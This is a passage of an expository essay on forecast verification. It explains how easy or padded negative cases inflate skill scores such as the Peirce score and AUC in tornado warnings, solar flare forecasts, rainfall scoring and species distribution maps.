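He didn't calculate how much f would have to move, but a small change is enough. Suppose that some years after the season above, forecasters catch 750 of 1,000 tornadoes and issue 2,842 false alarms, so the false alarm ratio has risen from 0.76 to 0.79. If f is fixed at 10%, the false positive rate has risen from 0.23 to 0.32 and the separation is still 1.15, so forecasters have lowered their threshold without gaining skill. If the second period instead has 12,600 difficult situations without a tornado, up from 9,000, f is 7.4%. The false positive rate is then 0.23 in both periods, the separation has grown to 1.43, and the whole improvement in the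 hit rate comes from greater skill.

The warning records are not enough to distinguish greater skill from a greater willingness to warn, because the answer depends on 3,600 correct negatives that nobody recorded.

Glahn preferred to judge by the official statistics directly. Between 1986 and 2003, the hit rate rose from about 30% to more than 75%, the false alarm ratio fell somewhat, and the average lead time rose from about 5 minutes to over 12. He called the improvement phenomenal, and it is hard to argue that a lower threshold alone would raise the hit rate that far while the false alarm ratio fell. He acknowledged that even these figures are imperfect, because staff search harder for damage where they expected a tornado, and a tornado outside a warning isn't counted as a miss if nobody finds it.

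### The drop of 2012

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, extended the analysis to 2016, kept f at 0.1, and did not cite Glahn. They call the value arbitrary and say it affects the results quantitatively but not qualitatively. They consider f unlikely to be as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.2, based on curves fitted to periods of several years.

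That range is too wide to give a useful level of skill. For the season above, an f of 0.2 gives a Peirce score of 0.15 and a separation of 0.38, while an f of 0.05 gives 0.55 and 1.64. The 7.4% that turned a change of threshold into a gain in skill is also well inside that range. Brooks addressed the problem more directly in slides from 2020, *The Relationship Between ROC, Performance, and the Quality-Decision Threshold Diagrams*. He notes that removing easy correct negatives raises f and lowers the measured separation, and asks whether the task is to distinguish a tornado from no storm or from a severe storm without a tornado. He again describes the ambiguity as quantitative, not qualitative. That seems right if f is wrong by the same amount every year, but Glahn objected that it might drift.

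The complaint weakens the main finding of the 2018 paper less than it weakens the earlier ones. The share of tornadoes with advance warning fell from 0.70 in 2011 to 0.53 in 2013 and 0.47 in 2014, and the false alarm ratio fell too. Brooks and Correia attribute both declines mainly to a higher threshold for issuing warnings, after official reviews of the 2011 tornadoes, especially the one in Joplin, Missouri, called for fewer false alarms.

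The hit rate doesn't include correct negatives, so recounting them can't explain a fall in it. The count only affects whether the false positive rate also fell, which would point to a higher threshold, or stayed level, which would mean forecasters had got worse. The average hit rate was 0.66 in 2008–11 and 0.51 in 2013–16. By the paper's rule of thumb, the hit rate changes about twice as much as the false alarm ratio, so the false alarm ratio would have dropped from roughly 0.75 to 0.67. With those figures, f would have had to jump from 10% to about 17% for the false positive rate to stay level. A jump that large within a year or two is hard to believe, but a drift of two or three points over the 1990s, while a new radar network was spreading across the country, is plausible.

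Other evidence does not depend on f. The mix of tornadoes by strength and duration was much the same before and after. Forecasters do better on outbreak days, so the false alarm ratio should have risen in years with fewer big outbreaks, but it fell. Severe thunderstorm warnings, which had not faced the same calls for fewer false alarms, changed little or not at all in 2012. However, the usual length of a tornado warning was cut from 45 minutes to 30 at the same time. A shorter warning is more likely to expire before the tornado forms, so some of the fall in the hit rate may have nothing to do with how much evidence forecasters demanded.

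Anderson-Frey and Brooks later provided part of what Glahn had asked for, an objective measure of difficulty. For each tornado and each warning, they used the instability of the air and the change in wind with height to work out the usual hit rate and false alarm ratio in such conditions. Forecasters warned of 63.5% of night-time tornadoes, against an expected 66.8%. For tornadoes from long lines of storms, they warned of 48.3% against an expected 64.2%, so those tornadoes are hard to forecast for reasons the two measurements don't capture. The expected false alarm ratio varied only from 0.748 to 0.760 between seasons. Adjusting for conditions makes comparisons between seasons and storm types fairer, but the data still include only tornadoes and warnings, so storms with neither are still missing.

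### Every square kilometre, every minute

Greg Stumpf and colleagues filled the cell by measurement. Their method divides the map into squares of one square kilometre and time into single minutes, and classifies each square afresh each minute:

- a hit if a warning covers the square and a tornado is nearby, usually within 5 km;
- a miss if a tornado is that close and no warning covers the square;
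- a false alarm if a warning covers it and no tornado is that close;
- a correct negative if there is neither a warning nor a tornado, and the radar reflectivity is above 30 dBZ;
- a non-event, which no score counts, if there is neither and the reflectivity is below 30 dBZ.

Reflectivity measures the strength of the radar echo, and the value used here is the strongest in the column of air above the square. Stumpf and colleagues added this storm-area mask because correct negatives would otherwise "overwhelm all other grid points". Users can choose whether to apply the mask and what threshold to set. Thirty dBZ is fairly ordinary rain, so a mask at that threshold removes clear skies from the test but keeps many showers that no forecaster would mistake for a tornado.

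The method first exposed a problem with false alarms. Under the official rules, one tornado report anywhere inside a warning verifies the whole warning, and a warning without one counts as a single false alarm, whatever its size. Stumpf developed the method in a series of posts, NSSL's *Examining warning practices for QLCS tornadoes* (2011), where he describes the extreme case. An office could issue one year-long warning for its whole territory, and a single tornado would make it a success. On 27 April 2011, a storm crossed Alabama and produced two violent tornadoes, one of which struck Tuscaloosa. Officially, the six warnings on that storm had a hit rate of 1, a false alarm ratio of 0 and a critical success index of 1. Scored square by square and minute by minute, they had a hit rate of 0.989, a false alarm ratio of 0.992 and a critical success index of 0.009.

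Few people would call those warnings bad. A tornado covers very little ground in a minute, and warned land ahead of it counts as a false alarm until the tornado arrives. The second version of the method therefore treats each square's continuous period under a warning or a tornado as one case, so a square warned at 3:00 and struck at 3:30 counts as a hit. This lowers the six warnings' false alarm ratio to 0.80, and their Heidke score is 0.293.

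The posts give Heidke scores only with the mask on, but the effect of removing it can be calculated. The Heidke score's limit, F1, is 0.329 for these warnings, so removing the mask would raise the score by at most 0.036. The Peirce score could rise more. The published figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.13 and a Peirce score of 0.87 with the mask on, and without the mask the score could approach 1.

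Changing the size of the warnings shows how much this matters. In NSSL's *The Benefits of Geospatial Warning Verification*, Stumpf replaced the real warnings for the same storm with simulated ones of three widths. The Peirce scores below are calculated from his hit rates, false alarm ratios and Heidke scores. In the last column, there are ten times as many cases without a tornado, and everything else is unchanged.

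| Width of warning at start and end | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Heidke | Peirce | Peirce, ten times the non-tornado cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 10 km | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 20 and 30 km | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 80 and 120 km | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

With the mask, the Peirce score is clearly higher for the standard warnings than for enormous ones four times as wide. With ten times as many non-tornado cases, the two score nearly the same, although the enormous warnings still falsely warn several times as much land. The enormous warnings also go from scoring about the same as the narrow warnings to scoring far higher. The Heidke score is highest for the narrow warnings, even though they leave more than a third of the affected squares without a warning, which NSSL considers a serious defect.

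The mask applies only to squares without a warning, a flaw its designers don't discuss. A square under clear sky counts as a false alarm if a warning covers it and is excluded if none does, so the set of non-tornado cases depends partly on what the forecaster did. This penalizes oversized warnings more, which may be welcome. But two forecasters working on the same storm are then scored on different sets of cases, and the false positive rate no longer describes any fixed population. Applying the mask to warned squares as well would fix this, but it would ignore every false alarm under a clear sky.

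*A Geospatial Verification Method for Severe Convective Weather Warnings* (2024) extended the method to the warnings of 2008–22 and calculated statistics by year, month and hour. Stumpf and Smith had earlier applied it to every tornado warning from October 2007 to the end of 2015, in *New Warning Verification Techniques for FACETs*. Over that earlier period, the number of false-alarm squares, counted minute by minute, fell by almost 60%. The false alarm ratio stayed very high but fell slightly, and the critical success index slowly rose. The fall in false-alarm squares fits the account in Brooks and Correia, because shorter and fewer warnings after 2012 would reduce the count.

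For that application, Stumpf and Smith defined correct negatives as all locations outside the warnings and the tornado areas, and did not mention a storm mask. This definition does not affect the trends they report, but it would greatly affect a comparison between Peirce scores from grids with and without the mask.

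## Solar flare forecasts and quiet stretches of the Sun

Unlike tornado researchers, who have to estimate their correct negatives, solar forecasters can count them. Satellites have tracked the Sun's X-rays since the 1970s, so the records show days without a strong flare as reliably as days with one. But many of the days without a strong flare were easy to forecast.

A solar flare is a sudden burst of radiation, usually from an active region, a group of sunspots where twisted magnetic fields release stored energy. Astronomers sort flares by peak X-ray brightness into classes A, B, C, M and X, each ten times as bright as the one before. Numbers mark the steps within a class, so an M5 flare is five times as bright as an M1. M- and X-class flares can disrupt radio and radar on the sunlit side of the Earth, and X-class flares can endanger astronauts.

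The number of sunspots rises and falls over a cycle of about 11 years, and strong flares follow the same cycle. From 1998 to 2024, at least one M-class flare occurred on 20.6% of days and at least one X-class flare on 2.6%. No X-class flares occurred between mid-December 2006 and mid-February 2011, or between mid-September 2017 and early July 2021. Those two gaps total about 2,900 days, or 30% of the period. Someone who knew only the stage of the cycle could have forecast "no X-class flare" on nearly all of those days.

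### The case for the Peirce score

Flare researchers usually call the Peirce score the true skill statistic. It became their standard largely because of *Towards Reliable Benchmarking of Solar Flare Forecasting Methods* (Bloomfield, Higgins and colleagues, 2012). The paper was a response to flare forecasting studies that used very different proportions of flaring and quiet regions, yet mostly reported the Heidke score, which depends on that proportion. In one study it reviewed, 13% of a sample of 55 regions had X-class flares, whereas the usual figure for a region on a given day was 0.4%.

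The argument is algebraic. If a test has twice as many flaring regions and the forecaster catches the same share of them, the Heidke score changes but the Peirce score does not. The same is true of adding quiet regions, provided that false alarms and correct negatives grow in the same proportion.

Adding regions leaves the score unchanged only if the new regions are as hard to classify as the old ones. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this condition in a parenthesis, saying that adding regions preserves the forecaster's success rate "if the added sample is random". Later researchers have tended to repeat the conclusion without the condition. For example, *Operational Solar Flare Forecasting System Using an Explainable Large Language Model* (2026) cites Bloomfield and colleagues for the claim that class imbalance does not affect the score, and uses the score as its main measure for that reason.

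The data in the 2012 paper show how easily the condition can fail. The forecasts use the McIntosh scheme, which sorts sunspot groups by size and structure into as many as 60 classes. Bloomfield and colleagues took each class's average number of flares per day, μ, from records for 1969–76 and 1988–96, and gave each new group a 1 − exp(−μ) probability of producing at least one flare in the next 24 hours. In the older records, the two simplest classes, AXX and BXO, had 10,513 daily entries and produced 6 X-class flares in total, while FKC, one of the most complex, had 120 entries and produced 37.

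The test used 22,276 daily records from 1996 to 2010, of which 92 had an X-class flare. The best Peirce score for X-class flares was 0.74, at a threshold of 1%. The hit rate was 0.86 and the false alarm ratio was 0.97, or about 79 hits and 2,640 false alarms. AXX and BXO sunspot groups never trigger an alarm at that threshold because their probability rounds to zero.

If the Sun had produced twice as many quiet regions with the same mix of classes, there would have been another 2,640 false alarms and the Peirce score would have stayed at 0.74. If the additional regions had all been AXX and BXO groups, there would have been no new false alarms and the score would have risen to 0.80. Bloomfield and colleagues were right that the score does not depend on the number of quiet regions as such, but the regions that appear in years near solar minimum are not a random sample.

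They also acknowledged that the 1% threshold led to severe overprediction. The threshold with the best Heidke score produced fewer false alarms but caught only a quarter of the X-class flares, and about 90% of its alarms were still false.

### The official US forecasts

Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, argue that the Peirce score is misleading for flares. Like Doswell and his colleagues, they object that when correct negatives are abundant, false alarms barely lower the score, so it reflects little more than the hit rate. They complain that many papers report Peirce scores above 0.8 without mentioning that almost all the alarms were false.

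In a study published in *Space Weather* in October 2025, Camporeale and Berger tested the flare forecasts of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). NOAA's forecasters start with the historical flare rates of the McIntosh classes, as Bloomfield and colleagues did, and adjust them using recent activity and their own judgement. They then combine the regions' probabilities and issue separate probabilities of an M-class and an X-class flare from the whole visible Sun for each of the next three days. Camporeale and Berger compared these forecasts with what happened on 9,828 days.

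They also compared the forecasts with methods that need almost no computation. Persistence predicts that tomorrow will be like today. Three other methods use only the sunspot number and the number of days since the last flare. One looks up how often flares followed similar conditions in the past, and the other two are simple statistical models, naive Bayes and logistic regression. A fifth forecast averages the others. Each month, they refitted the methods that needed training, using only earlier data. The initial training data covered the 17 months before 1998.

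Camporeale and Berger first used a threshold of 50% to turn probabilities into alarms. The official one-day forecast then correctly predicted 8% of the days with X-class flares, while persistence correctly predicted 21%. They next chose the threshold for each method that maximized its Peirce score. For the official forecast, that threshold was 5%.

| X-class flares, one day ahead | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Peirce | Heidke | AUC |
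|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Persistence | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Past frequencies | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Average of baselines | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.80 |

The rounded scores imply about 236 hits, 18 misses, 3,040 false alarms and 6,530 correct negatives for the official forecast at the 5% threshold. It therefore gives an alarm on one day in three.

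Camporeale and Berger conclude that the official forecasts do not outperform the simple methods. That is fair for M-class flares, where the official forecast and the average of the baselines score nearly the same. For X-class flares, which matter most, the official forecast is well ahead on the Peirce score and AUC. Persistence is ahead on the Heidke score, although it misses four in five of these flares.

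As Baggio and Muzy noted, the best threshold for the Peirce score of a calibrated forecast is the base rate. For X-class flares the base rate was 2.6% and the best threshold was 5%, which is the first value above the base rate on the fixed list of probabilities that NOAA's forecasters choose from (1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and so on). For M-class flares the base rate was 20.6% and the best threshold was 20%. Camporeale and Berger are therefore mistaken when they treat the 5% threshold as a sign of poor calibration because a well-calibrated forecast should have its best threshold near 50%. Their plots of forecast probabilities against outcomes are better evidence of poor calibration, since they show that X-class flares followed the higher probabilities less often than they should have.

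The official forecast is not a very good example of their main complaint, either. Its false positive rate is 0.32, far from zero, and this lowers its Peirce score by 0.32. Its false alarm ratio is so high mostly because X-class flares are rare. At the same hit rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.025 for half the alarms to be right.

Quiet years still raise the score. If the forecasters gave no X-class alarms during the two long gaps without X-class flares, leaving those 2,900 days out of the test would lower the Peirce score from 0.61 to about 0.47. The simple methods also show how much of the score comes from knowing the state of the solar cycle, since two numbers that anyone can look up are enough to score 0.42. The official forecast's lead over these methods is better evidence of the forecasters' skill than its lead over random guessing.

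NOAA's forecasters do not appear to have published a reply. Their earlier study, *Validation of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's solar flare forecasting*, compared the probabilities they issued from 1996 to 2008 with the look-up table they started from, to see what human judgement added. The Center also publishes ROC curves online for its flare forecasts since 1996, and warns that they are harder to interpret when there were few flares. A ROC curve for the whole record includes the quiet years and does not show what share of the alarms were false.

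### Before the first flare and after the last

Camporeale and Berger also examined two parts of the record separately, because astronauts need warning of the first dangerous flare after a calm period and need to know when it is safe to go outside again after a flare. The scores in this table are calculated from the published counts for the two parts and the approximate counts above for the full record. All use the 5% threshold.

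| | Full record | More than 30 flare-free days | 1 to 3 days after an X-class flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | about 236 | 56 | 150 |
| Misses | about 18 | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | about 3,040 | 1,257 | 576 |
| Correct negatives | about 6,530 | 5,735 | 38 |
| Hit rate | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| False positive rate | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Precision | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Peirce | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
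| Heidke | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Critical success index | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Camporeale and Berger describe the second column as covering days when the Sun had been quiet for over a month, but "flare-free" seems to mean only free of X-class flares. They drafted much of the paper with ChatGPT and printed their prompts in a supplement. In one prompt, they define this group by a variable called "X-days-since-last-flare". That would also explain why the group contains 7,058 days, or 72% of the record. The group can include months with many M-class flares, when a forecaster would have good reason to worry about an X-class one.

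This group also includes nearly all of both long gaps, so it mixes some hard negatives with thousands of easy ones. If we again assume that no alarms fell in the gaps, leaving them out would lower the Peirce score from 0.67 to about 0.54. The group has the highest Peirce score in the table, but its alarms are the least likely to be right.

The ten misses matter more than any of these scores. They are more than half of the roughly 18 misses in the whole record, and each was a first X-class flare after at least a month without one. Testing the forecast only in active periods would leave out all ten. On days with an X-class flare in the previous 30 days, the forecast caught about 180 of 188 flares, but that 96% hit rate doesn't measure how well it would warn an astronaut who is outside when the first flare in months occurs.

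The forecast has a different weakness in active periods, when it gives an alarm almost every day. In the three days after an X-class flare, there were 614 cases without another one, and the forecast stayed below the 5% alarm threshold in only 38 of them. Alarms on every day in these three-day periods would have been right 20% of the time, compared with 21% for the actual alarms. A mission planner waiting to resume a spacewalk would therefore learn almost nothing from the forecast at this threshold. This weakness is hard to see in the full record, because the forecast correctly gives no alarm on about two-thirds of all days without an X-class flare. Most of those days come from long calm periods, when a planner is less likely to consult the forecast.

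Precision and the critical success index are both highest in this last group, where the Peirce score is close to zero. X-class flares are about 21 times as common in the days after an X-class flare as after a calm month, so even indiscriminate alarms are right fairly often.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 0.06. The group has 765 cases, three for each of 255 flare days, so a day that followed several X-class flares was apparently counted several times. The group must therefore contain fewer than 765 separate days, and it gives more weight to the most active weeks. Camporeale and Berger also kept the 5% threshold they had chosen for the whole record, although the base rate in this group is 20%. Forecasters naturally give probabilities above 5% just after an X-class flare, but those probabilities might still distinguish more dangerous days from less dangerous ones at a threshold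 of 20% or 30%. The result shows that a single alarm threshold for the whole cycle gives a poor all-clear, but not that the forecasters have no skill after a flare.

### Which quiet regions to include

The NOAA test counts days, so it includes days when the Sun had no spots. Most machine-learning models for flares forecast each active region separately, so a spotless day contributes no cases. Their developers have to decide which quiet regions to include, once for training and again for testing.

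Leaving out negatives during training is normal. *ARENA* (2026) reports that without this step, its models predicted "no flare" for nearly everything. It removed negatives only from the training data and kept the original proportions in the test data. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues follow the same rule, because a resampled test doesn't show how a model would perform in operation.

*Solar flare forecasting with foundational transformer models* (2025) starts from a collection in which 80% of the images show regions with no flare. It also describes smaller versions with most of the quiet images removed, some with nearly equal numbers of positive and negative cases. A balanced set is useful for training but would greatly inflate precision if used for testing. If the official X-class forecast were tested on equal numbers of flare days and randomly chosen other days, its precision would rise from 7%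 to about 74%. Its Peirce score would stay at 0.61, so a reader could not tell from either score how many false alarms to expect in practice.

The kind of quiet region matters as well as the number. In *Flare Forecasting Algorithms Based on High-Gradient Polarity Inversion Lines in Active Regions*, Cicogna, Berrilli and colleagues (2021) compared 100 magnetic maps of regions about to produce an M- or X-class flare with 745 maps of regions that never produced one. This leaves out quiet days in regions that flared at other times, which are probably the hardest negatives. They kept the proportion of flaring regions the same as in an earlier study to make the two comparable, but the negatives could still differ in difficulty.

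Two groups whose work Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed had done almost the reverse, excluding every region that never produced at least a C1 flare. Bloomfield and colleagues objected that a working forecaster also has to deal with regions that never flare. That is a good reason to include them, but excluding them removes easy negatives and so would normally lower the Peirce score, while Cicogna's choice would normally raise it. Peirce scores from the two kinds of test are therefore not comparable, even though researchers adopted the score to compare studies with different samples.

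Storms of energetic particles sometimes follow flares. Rotti, Aydin and Martens (2024), in *Precise and Accurate Short-term Forecasting of Solar Energetic Particle Events*, trained classifiers to recognize 244 strong storms. Their negatives were 189 weak storms and 2,460 flares with no significant storm, and their best Peirce score was 0.85. Restricting the quiet cases to periods around flares sensibly leaves out times when a storm would hardly be expected. But the weak storms, which most closely resemble the strong ones, make up only 7% of the negatives. A classifier that labeled every weak storm as strong and made no other errors would have a Peirce score of 0.93.

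### Recent models with very high scores

Forecasters can show the effect of rarity by reporting precision alongside a ranking score. *JW-FD_V2* (2026) introduces a 15-year collection of flare data and tests four models on it, with flares at their natural frequency. AUC is between 0.82 and 0.86 for flares of C class and above, and above 0.84 for X-class flares, so on AUC alone X-class flares would seem about as easy to forecast as the broader group. But the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision across all hit rates, is between 0.50 and 0.62 for flares of C class and above, and between 0.01 and 0.05 for X-class flares.

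*EVEREST* (Žilinskas, Shorten and Mareček, 2026) has the highest Peirce scores among recent models, with 0.973 for flares of at least C class in the next 24 hours. Padding can't explain that figure, because the test has twice as many positive cases as negative ones. That share of positive cases is unusually high. In the data of Bloomfield and colleagues, only 18% of daily records had a flare that strong.

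Žilinskas and colleagues give the counts of positive and negative cases for two flare thresholds. Each case is a short stretch of measurements from one region of the Sun. Negatives are much more common in their test for flares of at least M5, the level at which NOAA issues alerts. With a 72-hour horizon, that test has 104 positive cases and 71,625 negative ones. A miss therefore lowers the Peirce score as much as about 689 false alarms.

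| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Peirce | Heidke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 92 | 12 | 45 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.24 | 104 | 0 | 115 | 0.47 | 0.998 | 0.64 |

At the lower threshold the Peirce score is almost perfect, although more than half the alarms are false. Žilinskas and colleagues assumed that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and chose that threshold to minimize the total harm, not for its Peirce score. Users can disagree with the 20, but it is at least a judgement about harm, while the 689 comes only from the number of quiet cases in the archive.

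The near-perfect score does not depend much on easy negatives, since it would still be 0.86 without 99% of the correct negatives. The precision is also far higher than that of NOAA's X-class alarms, though the two tests count different events and different kinds of case. A more serious doubt is that the positives might represent only a few flares, or even one active region. The measurements come every 12 minutes, so if each case starts one measurement after the last, the 104 positive cases cover less than 21 hours.

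Overlapping cases can also inflate a score. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues trained a model on one period and tested it on another, and its average Peirce score was 0.60. When they instead split cases from the same period at random, near-copies of the training cases ended up in the test and the average rose to 0.92. Žilinskas and colleagues avoided this by keeping each active region entirely in either the training data or the test data. But this does not increase the number of separate flares in the test, and if there are only a few, more correct negatives cannot make up for the shortage.

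## Rainfall scores and species maps over wider areas

Dry or uninhabitable land can pad a map with easy cases, much as quiet years pad a flare test with easy days. Weather services often score rainfall forecasts in a single table that covers a whole country, including any deserts. Ecologists who map where a species lives often have to decide how much of the surrounding land to count. Even without this padding, pooling places in one table can make forecasts appear skilful when they have no skill at any single place.

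### Skill from knowing the local climate

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, argue that many common scores credit a forecaster with skill for knowing how often the event happens in each place. The effect is easiest to follow in the Brier skill score, which meteorologists use for probability forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, so lower is better. The skill score compares this error with that of a reference forecast:

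Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast) / (Brier score of the reference).

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than the reference scores 0. The reference forecast is usually the event's average frequency, repeated every day. That average can be calculated separately for each place or across all places together.

Suppose half the sites in a region have rain on half of all days, the other half never have any, and the forecast at each site is always that site's rain frequency. At a wet site every forecast is off by 0.5, so the Brier score is 0.25. A reference forecast of the local frequency has the same score, so the skill is 0. The dry sites have a Brier score of 0, so the forecast's score over all sites is 0.125. If the reference is the pooled frequency of 25%, its Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and the skill score is 1 − 0.125 / 0.1875, or 0.33.

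The forecaster scores 0.33 without looking at a weather map. The whole score comes from including the dry sites, and it would rise to 0.47 with nine dry sites for every wet one. The dry sites also raise AUC, from 0.5 at the wet sites alone to 0.83. This follows from the mixture rule, because two-thirds of the rainless days are at dry sites.

More generally, a forecast of the local frequency has a pooled skill score of V / [p(1 − p)], where p is the pooled frequency and V is the variance of the local frequencies. The score is therefore higher when the places differ more.

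### Two islands without meteorologists

Hamill and Juras demonstrated this with an imaginary planet that has two islands. Daily temperatures vary randomly around an average that is above zero on one island and equally far below zero on the other. The event to be forecast is a temperature above zero. Each forecast consists of 100 random draws from the island's own climate, or one draw for the yes-or-no scores, and has no connection with that day's weather.

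The simulation covered 40,000 days per island and increased the gap between the two averages. All three scores tested rose with the gap. The set-up implies that when the averages are two standard deviations apart, the Brier skill score is about 0.46, AUC is 0.84 and the Gilbert score is 0.30. At four standard deviations, the values are 0.91, 0.98 and 0.84. Good forecasts could hardly score much higher, so the pooled scores would also hide most of the difference between a good model and a mediocre one.

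A second experiment showed that pooling gives more weight to places where the event is common. The event was now a temperature above 2. One island still had random forecasts, while the other had good ones, with a correlation of 0.9 between forecast and observed temperatures. When events were about equally rare on both, the islands had Gilbert scores of 0.00 and 0.42, and the combined score was 0.19. Hamill and Juras then tripled the spread of temperatures on the island with good forecasts, which made events there 11 times as common as on the other. That island's score rose to 0.53 and the combined score to 0.50. The random forecasts now barely affected the combined score, because nearly all the hits came from the island with good forecasts.

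This uneven weighting can also make a pooled score too low if the good forecasts are for the place where events are rare. In Hamill and Juras's experience, overestimates are more common.

In slides with the same title as the paper, Hamill and Juras consider the objection that a pooled score is correct as long as readers understand that it uses the pooled climate as its reference. They reply that forecasters can calculate scores this way but shouldn't, because differences in local climate then look like forecasting skill. The objection would be stronger if users didn't know their local climate, but a desert farmer already knows that rain is unlikely there.

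### Five millimetres of rain in winter

Hamill and Juras then scored precipitation forecasts for the contiguous United States, all made with the same model and method. The forecasts covered January and February from 1979 to 2003, at points about 32 km apart, and predicted, a day ahead, whether more than 5 mm would fall in 24 hours. Pooling all points and days in a single table gave a Gilbert score of about 0.415. When they sorted the points into six groups by how often more than 5 mm fell, scored each group separately and averaged the scores, weighted by the number of points in each group, the result was about 0.28.

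Most points scored well below 0.415. Scores were highest in the Southeast and along the West Coast, where heavy precipitation is common, and much lower in the northwestern Great Plains.

Some of the drop from 0.415 to 0.28 reflects real forecast skill. Hamill and Juras attribute the drop mainly to the uneven weighting from their second experiment, because wet places dominate the pooled table and the forecasts were better there. Someone in the Southeast has better forecasts than 0.28 suggests. The lower figure is fairer for a typical point on the map, but it gives a dry plain as much weight as an equally large area of the rainy coast. Scoring a forecast based only on local climate would show how much of the 0.415 comes from climate alone. Hamill and Juras recommend this check before any verification, though they do not report it for the rainfall data.

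### Averaging within groups

A single overall score can allow for local climate in two ways. The simpler one changes only the reference, by adding up the errors of the local frequencies instead of using one pooled frequency. In the wet-and-dry example, this lowers the reference's Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.125 and gives the correct skill of 0.

But the weighting is still uneven. The slides give an example of two sites where the forecast was 5% and no rain fell. One site had a local frequency of 5%, so the skill there was 0. The other had a local frequency of 25%, so the skill was 0.96. Adding up the errors before dividing gives an overall skill of 0.92, while the average of the two scores is 0.48. Hamill and Juras therefore also suggest grouping places with similar event frequencies, calculating a skill score for each group, and averaging the scores weighted by the number of cases.

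Even this average depends on the extent of the map. Dry places had low Gilbert scores in the rainfall data, so including more dry land would probably lower the average. Where the event never happens, the Brier skill score is zero divided by zero, so the analyst has to merge those places with others or leave them out.

Separate groups also need a lot of data. Twenty-five winters of January and February contain about 1,480 days. A point where the event happens on 1% of days would have about 15 events in that time, and a hit rate of 0.5 would have a standard error of 0.13. A single winter would contain fewer than one event on average. Grouping similar points helps, but neighbouring points share the same storms, so the number of independent events is smaller than the total count.

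Short records can also make skill look too low, because the local frequency then has to come from the test days. With ten independent days per site, the expected squared error is 10% smaller when the forecast is the frequency in that sample than when it is the true frequency. A forecaster who always forecast the true frequency would therefore score about −0.11 against the sample frequency, instead of 0. Hamill and Juras advise taking the frequencies from a long independent record, if one exists.

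Another remedy is to define the event by local standards, such as a day wetter than 90% of days at that place. The event is then equally common everywhere, and a forecaster can't raise the score just by knowing which places are wet. But a city planning for floods may need forecasts of rain above a fixed amount.

### Where a species lives

A species distribution model uses climate and terrain to predict where a species lives. It compares places where people have recorded the species with other places and gives each square of a map a suitability score. Confirmed absences are scarce because museum collections and atlases list finds but not failed searches. Researchers often fill the gap with pseudo-absences, places they choose where nobody has recorded the species. They have about as much freedom in choosing these places as meteorologists had when they had to estimate correct negatives for tornado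 warnings.

Lobo, Jiménez-Valverde and Real (2008) argued that widening the mapped area raises AUC. In their example, a species lives at 10 sites and is absent from 90, and a model predicts it at 20 sites, including the right 10. The hit rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 0.11, which gives an AUC of 0.94 with yes-or-no predictions. Adding 900 sites where the model correctly predicts absence would raise AUC to 0.995, but the species would still be absent from half the sites where it was predicted.

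This was an argument, not an experiment, but it plausibly explains why studies usually find rare species easier to predict than widespread ones. A rare species occupies a small part of the map, so more of the absences lie in places quite unlike its habitat. Lobo and colleagues also point out that the same false positive rate exaggerates a rare species' range more than a widespread one's. A rate of 5% adds an area about five times the true range of a species that occupies 1% of the map, but only 5% of the true range of one that occupies half the map.

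Barve and colleagues (2011), in *The crucial role of the accessible area in ecological niche modeling*, isolated the effect of the test area on AUC. They invented a species adapted to the climate around Lawrence, Kansas, and fitted a model to it. They then kept the model's output and the test records fixed and changed only the area from which they drew the comparison points. AUC was not significantly better than chance when this area was the species' range or the range plus 5%. It became significant when the area was 10–20% larger than the range, and highly significant when it was 40–60% larger. The demonstration used only 14 invented records.

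### Better scores for larger predicted ranges

Researchers often use the same pseudo-absences to fit a model and to test it, so changing them changes the map as well as the score. Chefaoui and Lobo (2008), in *Assessing the effects of pseudo-absences on predictive distribution model performance*, compared seven ways of choosing them for *Graellsia isabelae*, a threatened moth of Spanish pine forests. They had records from 136 squares, each 10 km by 10 km, and chose 1,360 pseudo-absences each time. For four of the methods, they used a preliminary model to rate every square's suitability from 0 to 100, then drew pseudo-absences only from squares at or below a limit.

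| Source of pseudo-absences | AUC | Predicted range (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Any square without a record | 0.960 | 68,400 |
| Suitability of 40 or less | 0.994 | 113,200 |
| Suitability of 30 or less | 0.996 | 121,200 |
| Suitability of 20 or less | 0.999 | 159,600 |
| Suitability of 10 or less | 0.9998 | 199,200 |

As the pseudo-absences became easier, AUC approached 1 and the predicted range almost tripled. The other two methods, based on the range of conditions at the recorded sites, fit this pattern less closely. One of them gave the largest predicted range, 245,400 km², with an AUC of 0.983. But choosing pseudo-absences at random gave the lowest AUC and the smallest predicted range of the seven methods.

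The larger ranges extend into northwestern Spain, where nobody has recorded the moth. Because the moth is conspicuous and well known, Chefaoui and Lobo believe it really is absent there. If they are right, the model with the worst AUC gave the best map of where the moth lives. The others are closer to maps of where it could live if only climate and terrain mattered.

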